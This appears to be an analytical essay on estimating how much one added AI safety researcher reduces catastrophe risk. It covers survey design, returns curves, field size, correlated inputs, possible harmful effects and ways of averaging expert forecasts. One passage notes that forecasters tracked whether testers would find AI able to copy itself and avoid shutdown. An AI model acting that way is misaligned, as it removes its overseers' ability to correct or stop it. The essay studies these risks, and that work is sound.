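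*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends showing published statistics in several formats at once, and a survey could easily do the same with each answer. A respondent who typed 0.001% would also see "1 in 100,000" and "10 microdooms", and could change the answer if either looked absurd.

A reference event can help when people know something that connects it to the question. During his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people, and guessed 1 in 70,000. The answer is about 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was nearly right.

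Karger said he didn't know whether this method works on average. His colleagues had early data from a few hundred people suggesting that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare events than others, but he wasn't sure the result would hold up. The method is also harder to apply to safety research. Rodriguez could compare allergies with thunderstorms, but no one knows of a fact that would help compare an added researcher's effect on AI risk with the chance of being killed by lightning.

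The respondents who chose the lowest number on the list showed that reference events also anchor answers. A survey that uses them should therefore randomly assign respondents to one of at least two lists, with one list extending to much smaller probabilities than another. If the median shifts with the list, the answers reflect the choice of list more than respondents' beliefs about safety research.

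### Asking for a share, or for parts

The doubling question avoids tiny numbers by asking for a relative reduction: "Out of 100 futures in which AI causes a catastrophe, how many would have gone well with twice as much research?" Someone can answer 2 or 10, and rounding distorts these answers less. Of the available remedies, this one has the best arithmetic justification, but people's answers may still be inaccurate.

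Picturing 100 cases can be difficult as well. The experts in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* found it demanding or impossible to imagine 100 patients with a particular form of a cancer that is rare in the Netherlands, even though they had seen some patients. A respondent who can't imagine the 100 futures may fall back on a familiar percentage, and an answer of 1 feels like the minimum on a scale from 0 to 100.

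The result still depends on the baseline, though. The college graduates' second median estimate of the baseline risk of AI extinction was 1/600,000 of their first. If a doubling averts 5% of catastrophes, it removes 1,000 microdooms using the first median and less than 0.002 using the second. So organisers should test the wording of the baseline question just as carefully, or calculate the result for several baselines and let readers choose.

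Splitting the question into parts lets people think about one step at a time, such as whether researchers will find a method and whether companies will use it, but how the question is split affects the total. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people what share of US deaths come from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%. A survey that lists five ways research could prevent a catastrophe will probably get a higher total than one with a single question.

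When people multiply the parts together, exaggerations compound, as they may have in Sempere's comparisons. If each of five factors is 50% too high, the product is about 7.6 times what it should be. Respondents who estimate both the parts and the whole can go back and find out why if their two answers differ tenfold, although the comparison alone doesn't show which answer is right.

### Order, ranges and independent answers

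Randomising the question order stops an order effect from pushing everyone's answers in the same direction and lets the organisers measure how much the answers differ between orders, but it doesn't remove the effect. Small surveys will also detect only large differences. If the answers have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and 20 people see each question order, the two groups' typical answers could easily differ by a factor of four by chance.

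Some elicitors ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that people don't fix on one number and then add a narrow range around it. The evidence for that order is mixed. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) found that people who first wrote down a best guess gave less overconfident ranges, the opposite of what that reasoning predicts.

Letting experts set their own level of confidence has better support. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a low value, a high value and a best guess for quantities with known answers. Ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so only 52% of the time. When the experts instead chose a range and then said how confident they were in it, the equivalent figure was 68%. They were still overconfident,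 even though these quantities are much easier to estimate than the effect of a safety researcher.

Collecting first answers privately keeps participants from anchoring on the most senior person in the room. Formal elicitation protocols usually include a private first round, which takes little effort. Participants may still anchor on figures they read years ago, so the survey should end by asking which published estimates they remember. Organisers can then check whether those who name Ord's one in ten mostly answer close to 10%.

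## From a doubling of the field to one added researcher

A funder deciding whether to support one more researcher has to convert an estimate of the effect of doubling the field into the effect of adding one person. Let *f* be the share of AI catastrophes that a doubling would avert, *N* the number of people in the field and *P* the baseline risk. The simplest conversion divides the effect of the doubling equally among the *N* newcomers, so each lowers the risk by *P* × *f*/*N*.

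Under logarithmic returns, the first newcomer is worth more than this average. Each doubling averts the same share *f*, so growing from *N* people to *M* people averts a share of

*f* × log₂(*M*/*N*).

For one extra person, *M* is *N* + 1. When *N* is large, log₂(1 + 1/*N*) is almost exactly 1/(*N* ln 2), where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. The next person therefore lowers the risk by

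*P* × *f*/(*N* ln 2) ≈ 1.44 × *P* × *f*/*N*.

Each added researcher is worth less as the field grows, so the last of the *N* newcomers is worth half as much as the first and 0.72 times as much as the average newcomer.

### How much the shape of returns matters

Other curves fit the same answer to the doubling question. In the earlier example, the field has 1,000 people, the baseline risk is 20%, and a doubling averts 5% of catastrophes, so the average newcomer averts 10 microdooms.

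| Assumption about returns | Next person | Thousandth newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: everyone adds the same amount | 10 microdooms | 10 microdooms |
| Logarithmic | 14 | 7 |
| Steeper: a person's value falls with the square of the field's size | 20 | 5 |
| Threshold: newcomers achieve nothing until the field reaches 1,500, then all add the same | 0 | 20 |

Returns can't stay linear for long, because at 5% per thousand people, 20,000 newcomers would avert every catastrophe. The steeper curve fits the view that research could avert at most 10% of catastrophes, however many people joined, and that doubling the field would avert 5%.

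The next researcher might be worth nothing only if the benefit depends on the field reaching a threshold size. Even then, if nobody knows where the threshold is, the next researcher's value comes from the chance that they bring the field to it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 and 2,000 people, expected returns are linear over that range. If it is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude, expected returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt argued. Only someone confident that the threshold is well above the field's current size should value the next researcher at zero.

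The other three curves differ by a factor of two, much less than the hundredfold range in modellers' estimates of *f*. Still, a commenter on the career estimate discussed earlier doubted that anyone could write down a realistic curve. Someone might think that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah is a hundred times better than anyone else in AI safety but still can't solve the problem alone, while a whole organisation such as Anthropic might. In that case, returns would rise before they fell.

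That estimate started from the average effect of existing researchers, which needs a correction in the opposite direction. The correction was based on the effect of halving the community, with the assumption that the value of each successive researcher falls exponentially. Under that assumption, if half the community would achieve two thirds of what the whole community does, the next person is worth about 46% of the average existing member. If half would achieve 80%, the next person is worth 18%. Respondents may find halving easier to imagine than doubling, since they know who is in the field now.

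### The 2022 inputs, worked through

Denkenberger and colleagues applied the logarithmic formula to figures taken largely from the Oxford model. They combined two estimates of the AI risk. The first, about 4%, was the total existential risk over the next century (16% on average) multiplied by AI's share of it (26%). The second was a direct estimate averaging 8%. They gave the first twice the weight of the second because splitting the question requires more thought, and got a combined risk of a little over 5%.

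| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| A doubling averts 3% of AI catastrophes, shared among 500 added people | 0.006% of catastrophes each |
| Multiply by 1.4, because the next person is worth more than the average | 0.0084% |
| Multiply by 2.3, because a newcomer brings in others | 0.019% |
| Multiply by an AI risk of 5.4% | 0.001 percentage points, or about 10 microdooms |

This result is for a whole career. At their average cost of $6 million per career, reducing the risk costs $60 million per basis point, near the low end of the estimates in the forum thread on that subject. But the factor of 2.3 includes recruits who also have to be paid, and Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out their pay makes AI safety look more cost-effective than it is. Including their pay at the same rate raises the cost to about $140 million per basis point.

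Ten microdooms is also well above the model's typical result. The 90% range for AI safety was 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ of humanity's future potential per dollar, or roughly 0.1 to 60 microdooms for $6 million, with a midpoint of 2.7 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying approximate medians of the inputs instead of their means gives about 2 microdooms. The mean is higher because several inputs are high at once in a minority of cases.

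The choice of distribution may account for part of the mean. The model uses a normal distribution for the eventual size of the community, and it is so wide that, unless truncated, it gives about a 2% chance of a negative number of people. Values just above zero are a bigger problem, because the model divides by this number, so a community of three people would make each newcomer look enormously valuable.

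### Why the microdoom models give both 49 and 10

The 2023 forum post that counted microdooms also estimated the value of one more person, at 49 microdooms with diminishing returns and 10 with linear returns. The two models also assume different reductions in risk. The diminishing-returns model assumes that growing from nothing to an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, while the linear model assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower it by 10 points.

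The post describes the first model in words, but this formula reproduces its result:

20 points × ln(351/350)/ln(100,000) ≈ 49 microdooms.

A workforce of 100,000 is 16.6 doublings from a single person, so each doubling is worth 1.2 points.

The gap between the two models comes from the shape of the returns curve. If growth from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 points, as in the linear model, but returns are logarithmic, the next person averts about 85 microdooms instead of 10, a factor of eight. The other assumptions narrow the gap, because the same expansion removes only 5.8 points in the diminishing-returns model. The next person still averts five times as much risk in that model as in the linear one.

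The shape of the curve matters much more here than in the earlier table because growing from 350 to 10,000 people takes nearly five doublings. This is a good reason to ask respondents about a single doubling. If they estimate the effect of a much larger expansion, whoever converts the estimate to a figure for one added researcher has to choose a curve, and that choice can affect the result more than the estimate does.

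The logarithmic result also goes out of date quickly as the field grows. It falls from 49 microdooms with 350 people in the field to 16 with 1,100, and beyond about 1,700 people it is lower than the linear result.

### How many people are in the field

In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, written for 80,000 Hours in January 2023, Hilton (2023) estimated the number at about 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research. Hilton left out people still training for the field, engineers whose systems might be used for safety research but weren't mainly designed for it, and about 800 people in complementary roles. He averaged the results of three methods, which gave means of 196, 267 and 580 for technical staff alone.

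AI safety organisations had about 600 technical staff and 500 staff in policy, governance and other non-technical work in September 2025, according to one count. The technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. The total of 1,100 is already above the 95th percentile of Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate of the field's size when risky AI arrives. If the field eventually has 5,000 people instead of 500, and the effect of doubling it is still 3%, their estimate of 10 microdooms falls to 1.

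Critics of the 2025 count found errors in both directions. It listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where a member estimated 18. It also listed 25 people at a Cambridge institute where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work concerns risks from advanced AI. Its figures for large AI companies look particularly low. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives the number of people focused on AI safety as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The 2025 count had about 105 people at these companies, so using Olson's figure would raise the total to nearly 1,400.

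Broader definitions give much larger numbers. The reference page *Safety Research & Resources* cites an 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including researchers at large companies and universities. Conference papers also suggest that the staff of dedicated organisations are a minority of safety researchers. A project that used a language model to classify papers found 999 on AI safety at two large machine-learning conferences in 2026, or 8.3% of those accepted. Of the 954 whose full text it could retrieve, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. The project did not rate papers on their relevance to catastrophe, however, so many of the others may have little to do with it.

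To estimate the effect of one added researcher, an analyst must divide the effect of a doubling by the size of the field respondents had in mind. If they imagined doubling a field of 1,100 specialists, dividing by 5,000 understates the value of each added researcher by a factor of more than four. A survey should therefore tell respondents how many people it counts as part of the field and who they are.

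### Replacement and recruits

The formula gives the effect of enlarging the field by one person, but hiring someone doesn't necessarily enlarge it. In the 2024 survey of community leaders, the average price they put on hiring the runner-up was about a third of the average price they put on leaving the role empty. If the same ratio holds for safety research, someone who takes a job that the runner-up would otherwise have filled adds only about a third of what the job produces.

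But the runner-up may take another safety job that would have gone unfilled, in which case the field still gains a whole researcher. If they leave the field instead, it gains only the difference in quality between the new hire and the runner-up. So replacement matters most when jobs are scarcer than suitable people.

Both seem to be scarce, at different levels of seniority. According to a 2026 review of hiring needs, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the author expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish that year. Organisations have trouble finding senior researchers to supervise them. A new graduate may therefore mostly displace another graduate, while an experienced researcher who can supervise three people with no other way into the field adds four researchers. The effect of adding a junior is less certain, because many fellowships also accept fewer people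 than they have room for.

Newcomers also attract others by teaching, founding organisations or making the field more respectable. Denkenberger and colleagues account for this by multiplying by the number of researchers each entrant adds, which they put at 0.75 to 5. Their estimate would be 4.5 microdooms without this factor, so the range implies about 3 to 23. Values below one already allow for displacement, so anyone who multiplies by this factor and then subtracts for the runner-up counts the same loss twice.

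When judging one person's career, it is fair to credit that person with recruits who would not have come otherwise. But if 1,000 researchers each claim credit for 2.3 people, their claims total 2,300. A funder paying for a large group has to estimate how many people the whole group would attract rather than add up the individual claims.

### Early work

A year of research now may be worth more than a year just before risky AI arrives, because later work can build on it. Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 20% a year for ten years, and a researcher's work in each year is worth 10% more than in the next. A year of work now is then worth 2.4 times a year of work in the tenth year. But it is only 1.7 times as valuable as it would be if all years counted equally, because everyone else's early work also counts for more, which makes the total larger.

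The 10% is an illustration, and it could even be negative if, as Cotton-Barratt warned, some early work is wasted.

### Inputs that move together

A reader of the 2015 calculator got what they called an "oddly high" chance of averting catastrophe, and traced it to two inputs, the eventual size of the community and the number of researchers one entrant eventually adds. Each could vary by orders of magnitude, and both depend on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives late, the field has time to become large, and a person who joins now has time to attract many others. The version the reader used treated the two inputs as independent.

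Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the first, AI arrives soon, the community has 500 people, and one entrant adds one researcher. In the second, AI arrives late, the community has 5,000 people, and one entrant adds ten. The entrant enlarges the field by 0.2% in both. But if a model draws community size and researchers added per entrant independently, a quarter of its cases combine ten added researchers with a community of 500, an increase of 2%. The average over all four combinations is then 0.6%, three times the correct figure. If both inputs varied by a factor of 100 instead of ten, the average would be about 25 times the correct figure.

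The calculator's makers accepted the objection. They thought the problem was less serious in their original version, which used single values similar to medians, but that version missed real cases in which several inputs are extreme at once. The simplest fix, which the reader had suggested, is to replace the two questions with one that asks by what fraction the community will be larger if one more person joins now. A more complicated fix is to model the arrival date explicitly. Denkenberger and colleagues' table still lists the two inputs separately.

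The baseline risk and the share of it that a doubling would avert can also be correlated. If AI is hard to make safe, the risk might be 50% and a doubling might avert 1% of it. If AI is easy to make safe, the risk might be 2% and a doubling might avert 20% of it. If the two cases are equally likely, a doubling removes 0.45 percentage points of risk on average, but multiplying the average risk by the average share gives 2.7 points.

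### When the effect is negative

According to Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen thought that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was helping to create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse the claim, but he said he hadn't seen the community grapple with it much.

Those companies already exist, so the next recruit is unlikely to have an effect of that kind. The recruit's ordinary work could still speed up AI, since research that makes models follow instructions better also makes them easier to sell. A commenter on the career estimate added that safety researchers have reasons to speak well of their colleagues and employers, which could make decision makers feel safer than they are.

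Even a small speed-up in AI development can cancel the small benefit of one researcher's work. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, bringing advanced AI forward by one day adds about 27 microdooms of risk. A career that averts 10 microdooms would then break even if it sped up AI by about nine hours. Nine hours is about one ten-thousandth of a decade. The four companies that lead the field have 11,000 employees in total, so a safety researcher who contributed as much to AI progress as their average employee might speed it up by nearly nine hours over a decade. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the progress comes from computing power and most safety research contributes less to progress than building models does.

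When the effect could have either sign, the expected value is the chance of a helpful effect times its size, minus the chance of a harmful effect times its size. If a researcher who helps averts 10 microdooms:

| Chance of harm | Expected effect if harm is as large as the benefit | If harm is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 microdooms averted | 10 averted |
| 10% | 8 averted | 7 averted |
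| 30% | 4 averted | 1 averted |
| 50% | 0 | 5 added |

Thirty percent isn't an extreme figure. In a published cost-effectiveness model, a hypothetical alignment project costing at least $8 billion has a 2.7% chance of having any effect. If it has one, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good.

A respondent might think an added researcher has a 70% chance of averting 10 microdooms and a 30% chance of adding 20. The expected effect is then 1 microdoom averted, but the respondent might well answer 10 if a survey asked only for the most likely effect. Organisers can avoid this by asking separately for the chance of harm and its size. They also need to tell respondents not to subtract the harm from their estimate of the benefit, or the calculation will subtract it twice.

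### AI systems as part of the workforce

The calculations so far have measured research effort in people, but AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking what share of AI research and development AI does. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic gathered about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 records. Its model Claude investigated how people and AI did them, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

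By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely on its own.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

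These figures cover AI research in general, so they don't show how much of the safety research AI does. According to IT之家, Anthropic warns that safety research's share of computing power doesn't represent the overall effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model.

The value of an added researcher now depends on whether they increase the amount of AI work done. Suppose that 1,100 people work on safety, that AI adds as much research as another 1,100 would, and that doubling the total would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19%. If the newcomer adds as much AI work as there now is per person, they enlarge the total by 1 part in 1,100 and avert about 13 microdooms. If the amount of AI work stays fixed, they enlarge it by 1 part in 2,200 and avert 6.6. If AI later does fifteen times as much research as people do, a newcomer who adds no AI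 work would avert 0.8 microdooms, while one who adds the average amount per person would still avert 13.

Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whether good human direction is scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. As long as that is true of safety research, an added person with good judgement can make otherwise wasted AI work useful, and the higher figure is more plausible. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system could also do alignment research. If it succeeded and safety research then needed few people, someone who joined at the end of 2026 would have little more than a year to contribute directly, and an estimate for a whole career would be far too high. Their work might then matter mainly for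 shaping what the automated researchers do.

AI use can also raise the cost of a researcher. OpenAI found that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Adding that to the $150,000 salary in the earlier examples brings the cost of one researcher to about $750,000 a year, enough to pay five such salaries. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day.

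Before asking for a number, a survey should therefore state what AI tools the added researcher will have and whether new money pays for those tools. It should also state whether AI work counts towards the total effort in the doubling question. If it does, a funder could double the field's effort by buying computing power without hiring anyone, and the answer would no longer estimate the effect of adding researchers.

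## Combining answers that differ by orders of magnitude

Once analysts have converted each respondent's beliefs into a risk reduction for one added researcher, the results will probably differ by orders of magnitude. Each result depends on the baseline risk, the share of that risk that more research would remove, and the amount of research people will do anyway. Moderate disagreements about all three multiply:

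| | Baseline risk | Share averted by a doubling | Size of the field | Next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 10% | 2% | 3,000 | 1 microdoom |
| Respondent B | 30% | 6% | 1,000 | 26 microdooms |

A and B differ by a factor of three on each of the three inputs, which is not much for questions this hard. But all three differences push in the same direction, so their estimates of the value of the next researcher differ by a factor of 27. If people's disagreements about the inputs were unrelated, typical gaps of a factor of three would combine into a typical gap of a factor of about seven.

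Separating the inputs also shows what would resolve a disagreement. If A accepted B's baseline risk but kept its own other inputs, A's estimate would rise to only about 3 microdooms.

### Disagreement about the baseline

Disagreement about the baseline is much better documented than disagreement about the other two inputs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 forecasters took part in a four-stage discussion, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and about eight times higher, 3%, among experts. If doubling a field of 1,000 people averts 5% of catastrophes, the average newcomer averts 0.19 microdooms by the superforecasters' median and 1.5 by the experts'.

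In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. The concerned experts came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

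| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

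The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree. It does show that discussion can do little to narrow a disagreement. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group spent a median of 31, but their estimates changed only slightly, and many participants didn't attribute those changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

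The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. The answer to one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average. Both groups cared whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments, and years without one would reassure the concerned group.

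Otherwise, the groups wanted different evidence. The concerned group's highest-ranked questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. News that alignment research was going well would therefore probably change the concerned group's views more than the sceptics'.

The groups' estimates were much closer for the risk of "severe harm" over a thousand years, which included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

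Experts who agree about the long-run risk can still disagree about the value of a researcher today. Someone who expects the danger centuries from now probably also expects far more people to work on it first. If a sceptic expects a hundred times as much research before then as another expert does, then under logarithmic returns the sceptic should value the next researcher a hundredth as much, even if both assume the same baseline risk.

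One reader of the results thought that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against its long theoretical arguments. Another suggested that the group needs such arguments because it is predicting a break with the past, whereas sceptics can point to history. Track records haven't settled this disagreement so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it is still unclear whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risk.

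### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's probability | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
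| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the estimates of existential risk, because humanity could recover from such a catastrophe. They suggest that some disagreement about the baseline comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. An analyst who knows only that one expert said 2% and another 10% can't tell whether they disagree about the danger or only about which scenario to expect.

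Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. Superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk even though they thought AI would probably cause a disaster of this smaller size.

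### Why sceptics and pessimists can both give tiny answers

Sceptics think there is little risk to remove, and extreme pessimists doubt that research can remove the risk, so both may expect little benefit from another researcher. They could still agree on how much progress the research makes if they measured it in odds, meaning the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of avoiding it.

Suppose AI turns out well only if safety research reaches some unknown level of quality. If the uncertainty about whether it will reach that level follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution, each improvement of a given size divides the odds of catastrophe by the same number, whatever the starting risk.

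An alignment researcher who put the risk at 20% used this idea to explain a disagreement with a colleague who put it at 99%. The researcher guessed that a spectacular research success might lower their own estimate to 10% and the colleague's to 98%. The researcher's odds would fall from 0.25 to 0.11, a factor of 2.25. Dividing the colleague's odds of 99 by the same factor gives 44, or a probability of 97.8%, which is close to the guess of 98%.

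| Baseline risk | After dividing the odds by 2.25 | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.05% | 0.07 points | 56% |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |
| 50% | 31% | 19 points | 38% |
| 99% | 97.8% | 1.2 points | 1.2% |

Sceptics and pessimists both expect a small absolute reduction in risk, but only pessimists expect a small relative reduction. The doubling question asks for a relative reduction, so sceptics and moderates can give similar answers to it, but pessimists will give lower ones.

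In the earlier worked example, doubling a field of 1,000 researchers lowers the risk from 20% to 19%. That divides the odds by 1.066, and the average newcomer averts 10 microdooms. Someone who accepts that factor but starts from a 99% risk should answer 0.65 microdooms, and someone who starts from 0.12% should answer 0.07. These three answers span more than a factor of 100, even though all three people agree on how much the added researchers reduce the odds.

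The calculation goes wrong if a low baseline comes from a step that research doesn't affect. Someone might say 0.12% because they think superhuman AI will almost certainly never arrive, but are nearly sure it would cause a catastrophe if it did. Research would then divide only the odds of catastrophe given superhuman AI, and those odds are so high that the overall risk would barely fall.

The change in odds also doesn't measure what research is worth to a funder. Dividing the odds of catastrophe by 2.25 lowers a 20% risk to 10% but a 99% risk only to about 97.8%, so research with that effect saves about eight times as many lives in expectation when the risk starts at 20%.

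### Mean, median and geometric mean

Suppose five respondents say the next researcher would avert 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 microdooms. The mean is about 22 and the median is 1. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is also 1. A funder willing to pay $1 million to avert each microdoom should pay up to about $22 million for the researcher if they use the mean, but no more than $1 million if they use the median or geometric mean.

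The median is the middle respondent's answer, and the geometric mean gives the typical order of magnitude. A funder who wants to avert as much risk as possible needs the arithmetic mean, because it is the expected reduction if each respondent is equally likely to be right. If a funder made five separate hiring decisions with this same spread of answers, and a different respondent turned out to be right each time, the hires would avert 111 microdooms in total, or an average of 22 each. A funder who went by the median would have expected a total of 5.

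But the respondent who said 100 supplies 90% of the mean. Changing a single answer shows how fragile each average is:

| Change to the five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 becomes 1,000 | 202 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 becomes 0.000001 | 22 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 becomes 0 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 becomes −50 | 12 | 1 | Undefined |

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other answers are, and the geometric mean has no useful meaning if some answers are negative. Replacing zeros with a small number doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which number is used. Replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a geometric mean of 0.63, while replacing it with 0.000001 gives 0.16. Leaving out zeros and negative answers would exclude the very people who think more researchers are useless or harmful.

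The mean has a different problem, which is that small surveys estimate it poorly. If answers follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the true mean is 14 times the median. With two orders of magnitude, it is about 40,000 times the median, and most of it comes from answers so high that a survey of 20 people would rarely include one. The survey's mean would then usually be far too low and occasionally enormous.

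### What forecasters have learned about averaging

Forecasters have also debated how to combine probabilities, and the main alternative to the mean is the geometric mean of the odds. One analyst compared the methods on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. The geometric mean of the odds had an average error score of 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the mean, where lower is better. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy by more than the difference between these two methods.

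*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, 5.5% is the correct probability to bet with.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The method gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.4%.

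A commenter answered with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and one person wrongly says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another commenter used the same numbers in an example where the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine say about 1 in 100 million because a random match is so unlikely. The tenth says 1 in 10 after looking up the sequence and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

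Organisers should therefore ask anyone whose answer dominates the mean to explain it. If the reasons seem weak, a funder can give that answer less weight. For example, giving the answer of 100 microdooms a 2% chance of being right, and splitting the remaining 98% equally among the other four, lowers the mean from 22 to 4.7. Switching to the median would also reduce the outlier's influence, but it would hide the judgement that the outlier is probably wrong. Funders could also use respondents' scores on test questions to help set the weights.

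Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the experts' estimates. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Combining their evidence gives 10%. If they had found the same evidence, the right answer would be 25%. Safety researchers read much of the same work, so when they agree, it is usually closer to the case of shared evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups would have learned a lot about AI risk from whether their own peers changed their minds, which also suggests that their opinions aren't independent.

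### The dispute over a 1.6% risk

The choice of average changed the main result of a much-discussed essay on AI risk. The essay split a loss-of-control catastrophe into six steps, such as whether alignment is hard and whether a misbehaving system could gain enough power to disempower humanity. In a survey, 42 people estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

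The mean of the results was 9.65%, but the headline figure was 1.6%, from the geometric mean of the odds. About half of the results were below 3%. Each result is a product of probabilities, so a single answer near zero makes it tiny, and high answers to the other questions can't compensate because no probability exceeds 100%. The author concluded that the risk is probably low.

Critics objected to using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. The essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. Another critic imagined a bet that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would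 put the chance at 9% and refuse the bet.

The figure also depended heavily on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when the author excluded extreme answers at a reader's suggestion. Drawing each step from a different person ignores the possibility that someone optimistic about one step is optimistic about the others. When the author multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the geometric mean of the odds gave 2.3%.

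The author defended the geometric mean as a summary of forecasts but cared more about the distribution, because low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different strategies. If a house has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on who wired it, the owner should find out who that was before buying expensive insurance.

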